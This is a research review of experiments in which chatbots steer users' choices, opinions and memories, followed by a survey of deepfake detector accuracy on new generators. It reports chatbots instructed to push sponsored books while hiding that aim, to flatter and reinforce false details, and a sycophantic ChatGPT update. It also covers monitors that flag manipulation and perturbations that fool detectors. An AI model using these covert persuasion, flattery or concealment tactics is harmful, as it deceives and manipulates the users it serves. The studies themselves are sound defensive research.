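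Agreement between sources can create false confidence. In *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025), the three-platform experiment in the table above, all the platforms had a similar slant. Only about one person in 18 showed awareness of the slant on any of them.

A user can also ask the same question about another country, as Liu and colleagues did. If the chatbot names the officials responsible for a police shooting in one country but gives only generalities about a similar shooting in another, the user can look up what the second answer may have left out. Asking for more detail, or asking in another language, may help show whether the first answer was merely short. None of these checks requires knowing the missing fact, but they take time, and people are unlikely to bother when an answer already looks complete. Sometimes the original document, such as the tenant's lease, is easier to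 consult than a second chatbot.

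## Can people notice an AI system steering their choices or memories, and does noticing help?

In recent experiments, most people did not report that a chatbot was steering them, even when it changed what they chose. Warnings helped most when they revealed the chatbot's goal or appeared just before a decision, but they seldom eliminated its influence. A chatbot can steer people by leaving things out, praising one option, casting doubt on another, or adjusting its arguments to what they say.

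### Choosing a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so people who ignored sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

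One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot, which ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one of these groups, the chatbot put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of those three groups also got a warning beforehand and saw "Sponsored" labels, and in another the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

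| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot, told to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no significant difference. Instructing the chatbot to persuade people raised sponsored choices by 34 percentage points compared with the neutral chatbot. The five models were about equally persuasive.

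After choosing, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotion. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

The 17.9% score is therefore an average, not the share of people who caught the chatbot. In that group, 22.3% of people reported bias, and an average of 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives 17.9%. When the chatbot hid its aim, 14.6% reported bias, and an average of 68.0% of the books they named were sponsored. Most failures came from not noticing any bias, since people who did notice could usually name the right books.

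Even the 22.3% may overstate how many people noticed bias, because some people apparently report it whatever they have seen. By the same arithmetic, about 12% of people using the search page also reported bias, and only 24.4% of the books they named were sponsored, close to what guessing would produce.

The labelled group's score is harder to interpret, because someone who saw the labels but thought the chatbot's advice was fair would have reported no bias and scored zero. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may have registered the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments.

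Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, not a significant difference. The published standard errors are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of 1, so labels may help modestly, but the experiment was too small to confirm it. The comparison is also between two separate studies, with the labelled chatbot tested about two weeks after the unlabelled one. Even a 12-point reduction would have left the chatbot more than twice as effective as the search page.

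### The price of hiding the aim

Concealment made the chatbot much less persuasive, cutting its advantage over the neutral chatbot from 34 points to 14. It also lowered the share of people who reported bias by about 8 points. A shop that only wants to sell sponsored books would do better without concealment. It makes more sense for a company that expects serious trouble if customers complain.

The transcripts suggest why the chatbot was so much less persuasive when it had to hide its aim. When it persuaded openly, it wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. It often added caveats to the unsponsored books or described them flatly, and these two habits predicted sponsored choices better than any form of praise did. When it had to hide its aim, the gap in length shrank to 29 words, the flat descriptions nearly disappeared, and it tailored its recommendations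 to the reader less often.

Differences in tactics and wording statistically account for over 90% of the gap between open and hidden persuasion. But the researchers did not control which tactics the chatbot used, so some conversations may have invited both more persuasion and more compliance. The trade-off between being effective and being hard to notice may also not be permanent, since models later than those available in early 2026 might find tactics that are both.

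To measure how much people valued their choice, the experiment also let participants keep the book or trade it for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had produced genuine conviction, because people in the persuasion groups were as attached to their books as the other participants.

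Another possible explanation is that most participants didn't much want any of the books, so they had little reason to resist a push towards one or to regret it afterwards. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet more than 60% of participants preferred a dollar to a book. The result shows that a chatbot can steer choices people hardly care about, which include a lot of shopping but not the choice of a mortgage.

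The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. The drop in the persuasion groups amounts to roughly one in seven of everyone there who had kept a book, sponsored or not, so the large majority still kept theirs.

### Leading questions from a chatbot

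Steering can also change what people remember, as the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed long before chatbots existed. *Visual memory* describes an experiment in which she and Palmer showed people films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars had been going. The average estimate was 32 miles per hour when the question used "contacted" and 41 when it used "smashed".

Loftus and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have since tested whether AI can do the same thing. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery. One group then took a memory test immediately. The others first answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of the five mentioned where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had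 arrived on foot.

One group answered these questions on an online form, and another answered them in a conversation with a chatbot that followed a fixed script. The last group talked to a chatbot running on a language model that the researchers had instructed to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. If someone said there had been a camera where the car stopped, the chatbot praised their attention to detail and added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle. The table shows how many of the five false details people reported as memories.

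| Questioning | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are percentages of details, although the paper in one place describes the 36.4% as a share of users. The scripted chatbot did not do significantly better than the form, so the chat format mattered little on its own, as in the bookshop. The difference came from the agreement and praise. A human interviewer who behaved the same way might have had the same effect, but the experiment didn't include one.

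The false memories lasted, but people who had never heard the misleading questions made more mistakes after a week than they had at first. This shrank the gap between them and the group with the agreeable chatbot from 26 points to 16.

Much the same team ran a follow-up, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), in which 180 people read an article. Most groups then either read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. A misleading chatbot led to more false memories than a misleading summary. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* points out that the researchers tested memory immediately, that the material had no personal importance, and that participants had no second source to check.

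Chatbots can also improve witnesses' memories. Dando and Adam (2025) built one that asked mock witnesses brief questions soon after an event, and these witnesses remembered more in a later interview (*Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*). A police force using a chatbot would have to check its questions for false premises and stop it from congratulating witnesses on their answers.

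### Edited photographs

The MIT group also studied pictures. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) gave 200 people two minutes to look through 24 photographs. Participants then played Pac-Man for two minutes, saw a second set that depended on their group, and answered questions about the originals. For two of the groups, the researchers had used AI to edit 12 of the photographs, for instance by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression.

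People who saw the original photographs again gave wrong answers to 18.9% of the questions about those 12 pictures. The error rate was 31.4% for people who saw edited photographs and 38.7% for people who saw short AI-generated videos made from the edited photographs. It was 23.7% for people who saw videos made from the unedited photographs, not significantly higher than for those who saw the originals.

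Participants learned from the introduction that the second set would be "filtered" versions of the first, and a label described the pictures as enhanced. Many still mixed up the two sets. The experiment can't show whether the label helped, because every group saw it, including the group whose pictures had not changed.

A wrong answer in this test isn't necessarily a false memory in the ordinary sense. Participants had about five seconds per photograph, so someone who had forgotten a detail might reasonably have relied on the newer picture. The measured rate of false memories also depends on how researchers count them. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* describes a study that tried to make adults remember getting lost in a shopping mall as children. Coders judged that 35% had a full or partial memory of this invented event, but only 14% of participants said they remembered it.

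*Time in mind* lists three explanations for how misleading information gets into memory. It may overwrite the original memory, both versions may survive with the false one easier to retrieve, or people may remember both but confuse where each came from. A warning after the event has a better chance of working in the last two cases, because the accurate memory can still be recovered.

### Warnings during a conversation

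Few people notice steering unaided, so some researchers have built software to point it out. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) designed a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when a separate program detects one of five manipulative behaviors. These include empty flattery, one-sided praise for a brand and claims to have human feelings.

In one experiment, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and then to research a presentation. The researchers had scripted ten of its 28 replies to be manipulative. After each of these ten, participants had to accept or reject the chatbot's recommendation. They could also flag any reply that looked manipulative, and 80% flagged none of the ten.

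| Protection | Manipulative replies flagged | Steered recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Barking dog, warning can be dismissed | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Barking dog, warning requires a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warnings made a significant difference compared with no protection. In one task, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than its neighbour. Half of the unprotected participants chose it, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissable warnings. The researchers had predicted that making people write a reply would work best. But each group had only 30 people, so the experiment can't establish which of the four protections works best.

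The people who resisted best did not flag significantly more replies, and afterwards they did not rate the conversation as more manipulative. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate. The flagging figures are weak evidence for this, because flagging was optional and people with a barking dog may have felt the dog had already flagged the replies for them. The ratings are harder to explain, since the barking had repeatedly warned these people that something was wrong.

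The barking may just have made people warier of the chatbot in general. The dog barked about 13 times per person, and about four of those barks followed replies that the researchers had not scripted to be manipulative. No group used an honest version of the chatbot, and some people would have accepted many of its suggestions without the flattery, so the 71.7% does not measure the manipulation's effect.

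A more detailed warning had a larger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot that secretly promoted something harmful. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it might nudge them towards high-risk decisions. After the third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw a tag on each manipulative reply, which they could click to see which phrase was manipulative, how it might work and what it might be meant to achieve.

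Participants rated their agreement with a relevant statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Without the tags, they moved 15.3 points towards the view the chatbot was promoting. With the tags, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less.

No ordinary user could get such a warning today, because the researchers had the chatbot itself write down its tactic and hidden goal before each reply, and the interface displayed these as tags. The researchers also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with a κ between 0.35 and 0.49 (zero is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model's labels barely agreed with theirs (κ between 0.01 and 0.11).

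The program behind the barking dog did better, matching the script on about 80% of replies. But a program that never barked would have matched it on 64%, and much of the scripted manipulation was blatant; in some replies, for example, the chatbot claimed to have personal memories. Smith and colleagues had made their chatbot subtler after early testers recognised the manipulation by themselves. Software may therefore be most reliable at detecting the manipulation that people can most easily spot without help.

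Even with the tags, participants challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6% of their messages. They argued with what it had said in 28.4% and showed no resistance in 40.5%. People who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's view, although this is only a correlation. The tags also lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's honesty and advice. The lower opinion was deserved here, but the experiment didn't include an honest chatbot with mistaken tags, so we can't tell from it how much good advice people would reject if the tags were wrong. Some participants may also have adjusted their final ratings because the tags made it obvious what the researchers were studying.

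### Disclosing the aim

A simpler approach is to tell people about the chatbot at the start. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two ways of doing this. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 political issues with a chatbot that argued for a particular policy. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a prominent label marking the conversation as AI-generated, modelled on the European Union's label for such content. A third saw the same label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order not to reveal its goal.

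Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no disclosure and by 13.1 points with the AI label. The experiment was large enough to rule out more than a small benefit from the label. Of the people shown the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, but it added no new information because 98% to 99% of people in every group knew that they had been talking to an AI chatbot.

When participants could see the instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points. These participants argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. The disclosure worked about equally well whether people already leaned towards the policy or against it.

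This seems to conflict with the bookshop experiment, where a warning that the chatbot would promote certain books had no significant effect. The political card was more specific. It disclosed the promotion, but also the method and the instruction to conceal the goal. People may also guard their political opinions more carefully than their choice of novel. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed everything at once, so their experiment can't show which part of the card mattered.

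Disclosure halved the chatbot's effect. Some of the remaining effect may be reasonable, since the chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, and a good argument is still good when the person making it wants to win. This kind of disclosure could make people resist sound arguments along with misleading ones. It also depends on the campaign telling the truth about the chatbot's instructions, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit.

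### Videos that viewers know are fake

A deepfake video can influence people even when they have been told it is fake and don't have to detect that themselves. In three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026, *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*) showed participants a deepfake of someone who appeared to confess to a crime or a moral transgression. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake, but it still influenced them.

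The first two experiments used a one-minute clip of a fictional local politician, John Carter, talking quietly in a bar, according to the supplement to Clark and Lewandowsky's *Seeing is Believing*. Viewers knew nothing else about Carter, so some may have relied on the fake confession because they had to answer somehow. They might give less weight to a fake of a familiar politician.

In another experiment, described in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a deepfake showed a witness accusing someone. Some viewers were warned that the video was fake and heard a voiceover that undermined the witness's credibility. Together, the warning and voiceover reduced the video's effect on how guilty the accused seemed by only about half. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in which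 deepfakes reduced support for political candidates even among viewers who suspected a fake. Fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

One possible reason is the confusion of sources that *Time in mind* describes. A viewer may remember the confession but forget that it came from a fake. Another possible reason is that a viewer can reject the recording and still suspect some truth behind it.

*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) offers more encouraging evidence about corrections. In an experiment with 443 people, homemade deepfakes planted false memories of invented political scandals and in some cases reduced voting intentions by up to 20%, although they were not consistently more effective than plain text. A follow-up with 300 people found that the fakes had no lasting measurable effect on beliefs or memories after participants received a thorough explanation. But participants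 in such a study hear the explanation straight away from the people who made the fake, while someone who sees a deepfake online may get the correction days later or from a source they don't trust, or may never get one.

### How easily people change their minds

These results may make people look more gullible than they are. Most people don't easily give up views they care about, and the researchers often chose conditions that favoured persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr picked 60 issues on which an earlier chatbot had been relatively persuasive. Smith and colleagues used the eight statements that had produced the largest shifts in a previous study, then steered participants towards topics they were unsure about. These choices make it easier to tell whether a warning works, but a shift of 13 or 15 points under such conditions is not typical of political conversation.

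Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also required participants to send at least two messages. Outside the study, people can ignore an unwanted message from a political campaign, and a disclosure might make more of them do so, but the study couldn't measure this. Some attempts at influence had little effect even in the laboratory. Moving sponsored books to the top of a search page raised the share of people who chose one to only 22.4%, which was not significantly above chance.

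Many of the effects may also fade. Most of these experiments measured opinions or choices within minutes, though there is some evidence that the effects can last. The false memories of the robbery were as common after a week as on the first day, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research in which the effects of talking with a chatbot sometimes lasted for weeks.

The evidence on important decisions is thinner. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a national trial with 6,474 people in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice about health, careers or relationships after a 20-minute conversation. Over 60% did so even when the recommendations were high-stakes. But following advice isn't the same as being manipulated, and much of the advice may have been good.

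Persuading people is hard for humans as well as chatbots. Both Salvi and colleagues and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite experiments in which language models persuaded people at least as well as human opponents did. Even if a chatbot changes only one mind in fifty, it can hold thousands of conversations at once, so it can reach far more people than a human canvasser with the same success rate.

In nearly all these experiments, somebody had told the chatbot what to promote or how to manipulate. Outside the laboratory, steering can arise without such a plan. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after it began to validate users' harmful or delusional statements excessively. Quoting the chatbot's instructions would help little in such a case, because they need not mention flattery. A monitor that reads the conversation could still catch it. In the Watchdog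 experiment, people followed 77% of the suggestions that came with flattery and flagged only 4% of those replies.

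## Can software catch what people miss?

Software can sometimes catch fakes that people miss. In one recent experiment, people could barely distinguish one video generator's fakes from real footage, while several detectors distinguished most of them. But the same detectors did badly on many other new generators. Even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms if it checks ordinary material in which fakes are rare.

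### How a detector learns

Developers begin with a large collection of items that they have labelled real or fake. For each item, a neural network produces a score p between 0 and 1, where 1 means certainly fake, and the training software calculates a penalty:

penalty = −log p for a fake item, or −log(1 − p) for a real one

A fake that scores 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total penalty, and one that scores 0.2 adds 1.61. The software computes the gradient of the penalty, uses it to adjust the network's internal numbers slightly so that the penalty falls, and repeats this many times. Making an adversarial perturbation takes the same kind of calculation, but changes the picture instead of the network.

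The labels don't specify what makes an item fake, so the network learns whatever separates the two groups. Developers can influence what it learns through the network's design and the form of the picture they feed it. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) describes several kinds of trace that picture detectors use.

One sign of a generated picture is a pattern in its frequencies. Any picture can be broken down into waves, from broad shading to pixel-sized detail. Many generators work on a small grid of numbers and then enlarge it, which leaves regular patterns in the fine detail. Camera pictures usually lack these patterns, and people can't normally see them. Shrinking or compressing a picture removes fine detail, so it can remove the patterns too.

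Other detectors pass the picture through part of a generator and measure how much it changes. A generated picture tends to come out almost unchanged because the generator can easily produce it, while a photograph changes more.

A newer approach starts with a large network already trained on a broad range of pictures, for example by matching millions of them with captions. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and developers train a much smaller classifier to tell real pictures from fake ones using those features.

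Video detectors can also look for unnatural changes from one frame to the next. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) describes a detector from the company BitMind that combines several of these methods. The detector's model for videos of people crops to the face and uses general image networks, a network trained on motion, and a frequency check.

Combining detection methods helps because different methods fail on different fakes. When Miyachi and Uys tested the four networks in BitMind's picture detector separately, one scored an AUROC of 0.21 on a set of face swaps, while two others scored 0.95. The combined detector scored at least 0.85 on each of 31 kinds of fake.

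### Learning the wrong thing

If all the real pictures in a training set are compressed files from the web and all the fakes come straight from a generator, a network can score almost perfectly by detecting compression. On social media, where nearly every picture has been compressed, that network will classify most fakes as real. Miyachi and Uys cite research showing that both compression and picture size distorted results on GenImage, a widely used collection of more than a million pictures.

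Researchers usually compare detectors on shared test collections called benchmarks. A high score may mean that a detector has learned to recognise signs of fakery, or only that the benchmark is easy. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how easy benchmarks are with a deliberately simple classifier. They took a network trained on ordinary video, left it unchanged, and fitted a weighted sum of its features to separate real clips from fakes made by a single generator.

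On a benchmark with 31 video generators, this simple classifier averaged an AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.898 for Effort, the best specialised detector. The classifier also came close to the best detector on face videos (0.797 against 0.830), and on a 2019 speech benchmark it beat four of the five leading systems.

Pagon and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks largely reward a general understanding of video, pictures or sound. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a specialised detector has learned anything more. This doesn't prove that the detectors rely on shortcuts, because general features may be good at revealing fakes, which is why many developers build on them.

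Scores also varied widely around the average. The simple classifier scored 1.00 on the generator it was trained on and 0.63 on the hardest one. It generally did better on generators whose output resembled the training fakes. A benchmark can therefore include dozens of generators without testing many new kinds of fake.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a collection of fakes that circulated on social media in 2024, was an early sign that detectors perform worse in ordinary use than on benchmarks. According to Miyachi and Uys, the AUROC of leading open-source detectors was 45% to 50% lower on this collection than on academic benchmarks, and no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy. Those results are dated because both the fakes and the detectors have changed, but newer tests have found similar drops.

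### DF26: new videos of people speaking

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), released in September 2026, is one of the most recent tests. It contains 271 real clips and 2,420 generated ones, each showing one person speaking informally to the camera, in a studio interview or in an official statement. The fakes come from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Grok Imagine 1.0.

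The researchers tried to make each fake match a real clip. An AI model described four frames of the real video, and every generator received that description. Three of the generators also made a second version that started from the real clip's first frame. All the clips were silent, five seconds long and the same picture size. The researchers excluded real videos with captions or logos because a detector could have used these to tell real clips from fakes.

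They then tested nine published detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of videos with manipulated faces. The detectors' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 on a 2025 benchmark of face swaps and animated faces, but from 0.44 to 0.70 on DF26. Effort, which led on the benchmark with 31 generators, came last with 0.44, probably because this version was trained only on the 2019 collection.

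A score below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate real clips as more likely to be fake than the fake ones. Eight of the nine detectors scored below 0.5 on Grok Imagine, and Effort scored only 0.14. These detectors pick up a real difference between real and fake clips but apply the labels backwards. This may be because older face swaps had visible seams and blurring. Clean generated videos lack these flaws, while compressed real ones may have similar flaws. Reversing Effort's answers would improve its results on Grok Imagine but worsen them on other generators, so it would help only someone who already knew where a video came from.

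### What people saw in the same videos

Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, labelled clips from DF26 and two older collections. They completed 232 sessions of 30 clips each and could replay each clip up to ten times. Shykula and colleagues estimate that about 118 people took part.

They caught 52.6% of the DF26 fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in the older collections. They also wrongly called 24.0% of the real DF26 clips fake. Shykula and colleagues, whose paper is subtitled "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", describe the 52.6% as near chance.

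That is too strong, since guessing with the same false-alarm rate would have caught only about 24% of the fakes. The volunteers' sensitivity was:

d′ = z(0.526) − z(0.240) = 0.065 + 0.706 ≈ 0.77

This is almost the same as the d′ of the imaginary observer who caught 60% of fakes with 30% false alarms. With equal numbers of real and fake clips, it means being right about 64% of the time. Under the bell-curve assumption, it corresponds to an AUROC of 0.71, about as good as the best of the nine detectors. (The published counts for individual generators add up to 51.1% of fakes caught instead of 52.6%, which would lower d′ only to 0.73.)

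"Near chance" is accurate for one kind of fake, the videos that the generator LTX 2.3 made from a real first frame. People caught 27 of these 107 fakes (25.2%), for a d′ of about 0.04, where 0 is chance. There were too few answers to rule out a slight ability to spot them, but Shykula and colleagues reasonably conclude that these fakes looked like real footage. The face, clothes and room all came from a real video, so only the movement could give the fake away.

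Three detectors had AUROCs of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84 on these same clips, so they must have used traces that people couldn't see. People caught 76.5% of Grok Imagine's fakes, but most of the detectors did worse than guessing on them. How realistic a video looks is therefore a poor guide to whether software can detect it.

### Retraining on one new generator

Old training data seems to explain much of the failure. Shykula and colleagues trained a new version of GenD-PE, the detector with the best overall score, using only official statements from DF26. The fakes in the training data were 71 clips that HunyuanVideo 1.5 had made from real first frames. The researchers then tested both versions on the informal clips and interviews. The table lists both versions' AUROCs and the share of fakes that people caught across all the clips.

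| Generator | People caught | Original detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.5% | 0.665 | 0.968 |
| Veo 3.1 | 47.5% | 0.766 | 0.956 |
| Wan 2.6 | 75.2% | 0.883 | 0.931 |
| Kling 3.0 | 58.5% | 0.710 | 0.699 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5, from text | 42.7% | 0.887 | 0.853 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5, from a real frame | 46.0% | 0.685 | 0.832 |
| Wan 2.2, from text | 52.1% | 0.652 | 0.841 |
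| Wan 2.2, from a real frame | 33.6% | 0.691 | 0.658 |
| LTX 2.3, from text | 45.4% | 0.798 | 0.824 |
| LTX 2.3, from a real frame | 25.2% | 0.865 | 0.670 |

The gains on Grok Imagine and Veo are remarkable for so little training material, especially since the new version wasn't trained on anything from either generator. But it didn't improve on Kling, and it did much worse than the earlier version on the LTX fakes that people found hardest to spot.

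The result also depended on which video generator supplied the training data. Retraining on HunyuanVideo raised the average AUROC from 0.760 to 0.823, Wan 2.2 hardly changed it, and LTX lowered it to 0.723. A developer could train on all three, but the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

Some of the gain could still come from the detector picking up differences in compression. The real clips had already been compressed before the researchers saved them again, and some of the generated ones may not have been. The detector is less likely to have simply learned to recognise one source of real video, because most of the real clips used for training came from a different collection than those used for testing.

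### Pictures and phone cameras

Detectors of AI-generated pictures have the same problem with new generators. Von Stryk and Keuper tested 12 of them, as published, on 10,000 pictures from a 2026 detection contest. The developers had reported AUROCs of 0.85 to 1.00 for nearly all of the detectors, but on these pictures the detectors scored between 0.42 and 0.62. Five did better than guessing, five did worse, and two were indistinguishable from it.

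With thresholds set to allow false alarms on 5% of real pictures, no detector caught more than 13.5% of the fakes. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, none caught more than 3.8%. These detectors had not been retrained on newer generators, so the results are weak evidence about commercial tools whose makers update them, but they matter to anyone who downloads a free detector because of its published score.

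von Stryk and Keuper then ran the detectors on 9,115 real smartphone photographs. Phones now combine several exposures and use neural networks to remove noise, and some researchers worry that detectors will mistake this processing for fakery.

The number of photographs a detector flagged depended heavily on its threshold. The researchers set each threshold at the point where the detector missed fakes as often as it raised false alarms. A detector called UnivFD flagged 0.2% of the phone photographs when its threshold was set using older generated pictures, and 39.1% when it was set using the 2026 pictures. The first threshold would miss almost all modern fakes, despite its low rate of false alarms.

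With the newer thresholds, the 12 detectors flagged between 17% and 91% of the phone photographs. These false alarms may not all be specific to phone photographs. A detector with UnivFD's AUROC of 0.60 has a false alarm rate of about 43% when its threshold is set to make false alarms and misses equally frequent, so flagging 39% of the photographs is roughly what we should expect from it. The detectors that flagged around 90% did have a particular problem with these photographs.

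The study found little support for the worry that heavy phone processing makes detectors flag real photographs. Only two detectors flagged photographs from phones with heavy processing significantly more often, and four flagged them less often. But almost none of the photographs came from phones released after 2020, so the question remains open for current phones.

### When fakes are rare

Suppose a website checks 10,000 pictures, 100 of them fake, using a detector that catches 13.5% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real pictures. It will flag about 14 fakes and 495 real pictures, so fewer than 3% of the pictures it flags will be fake.

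If π is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is:

πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

A picture that passes the check is only slightly less likely to be fake than an unchecked one. About 86 of the roughly 9,491 pictures that pass are fake, or 0.9%, compared with 1% of all pictures before the check.

At this base rate, the hit rate must be 99 times the false-alarm rate for half the alarms to be right. Even a detector that caught every fake would need a false-alarm rate of no more than about 1%. A larger share of alarms are right where fakes are common. If half the pictures that users report to the website are fake, 73% of the same weak detector's alarms on them will be right, although it will still miss most of the fakes.

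### Commercial detectors and chatbots

Commercial detectors can do much better than free ones. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared five commercial services, seven general AI models that can interpret pictures, and 24 open-source detectors on the same 100 pictures, which the researchers had chosen to be difficult. The pictures included face swaps, frames from generated videos and real photographs with small AI edits.

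| Detector | AUROC | Fakes caught | Real pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 0.979 | 98.7% | 3 of 21 |
| TruthScan | 0.923 | 35.4% | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | 0.900 | 30.4% | 0 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | 0.890 | 83.5% | 2 of 21 |
| Sightengine | 0.702 | 25.3% | 0 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.791 | 35.4% | 0 of 21 |
| Gemini | 0.700 | 51.9% | 1 of 21 |

TruthScan and Hive usually scored fakes higher than real pictures, but they missed about two thirds of the fakes because Deshmukh and colleagues counted only scores above 0.5 as fake. A lower threshold would catch more fakes but also flag some real pictures. The median AUROC was 0.57 for the open-source detectors and 0.63 for the general AI models. The best open-source detector, DRCT, scored 0.87, higher than any of the general models, so asking a chatbot whether a picture is real is a poor substitute for using a good detector.

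The test had only 21 real pictures, far too few to measure false-alarm rates. A detector that wrongly flags 13% of real pictures would have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of these. Neural Defend flagged three, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 3% to 36%. If it were 14%, the detector would flag about 99 of the 100 fakes on the imaginary website, but also about 1,400 real pictures.

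Deshmukh and colleagues ran each system once, and they describe the collection as a stress test that doesn't estimate how accurate the systems are in use. Most of the pictures were at most 256 pixels across, so the results may not apply to larger ones.

### Detectors that keep learning

BitMind tries to keep up with new generators by running a continuous competition. Some participants earn rewards for making fakes that current detectors miss, and others for submitting detectors that catch them. The company builds its product from the winning designs and the new fakes.

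Miyachi and Uys, both of BitMind, tested versions of the company's detector from different dates on the same recent pictures and videos. Between the November 2025 and April 2026 versions, AUROC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 on pictures and from 0.864 to 0.936 on videos. The later versions had already trained on other output from the same generators, so the test measures how well BitMind caught up with those generators, not how well its detector handles unfamiliar ones. The detector's design may also have changed between versions, so newer training data may not explain the whole improvement.

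A further test used fakes made more than two months after the April version was finished. The detector caught 92.3% of the pictures and 80.0% of the videos. But the fakes came from BitMind's own competition. The test also included no real pictures or videos, so it couldn't measure how often the detector would raise false alarms at the same setting.

On *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, BitMind's detector scored 0.915 on pictures and 0.822 on videos. These scores are slightly above the best commercial results published with that collection (0.90 and 0.79), but BitMind's detector had the advantage of training data from 2026. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught 58% of the fake pictures and 24% of the fake videos. On the imaginary website, it would catch 58 fakes if the items were pictures, or 24 if they were videos, and raise 99 false alarms in either case.

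The company deserves credit for publishing these weaker figures, but outside researchers should repeat the tests. Miyachi and Uys acknowledge that an independent audit found that public detection tools, including BitMind's, missed many fakes.

Detectors also struggle with small edits. When software had filled in only part of a real picture, BitMind's detector usually gave the edited picture a higher fake score than a real one, with AUROCs of 0.98 or more for four such tools. At its standard threshold, however, it caught only 41% to 53% of the edited pictures. Deshmukh and colleagues also report that AI edits of real photographs were the hardest group to detect in their test. This weakness makes it harder to detect suppression, such as the removal of one person from a photograph.

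People also alter fakes on purpose to avoid detection. In one of BitMind's tests, perturbations computed to fool seven other detectors lowered its AUROC from 0.97 to 0.70 at the largest perturbation size tested.

### Combining people and software

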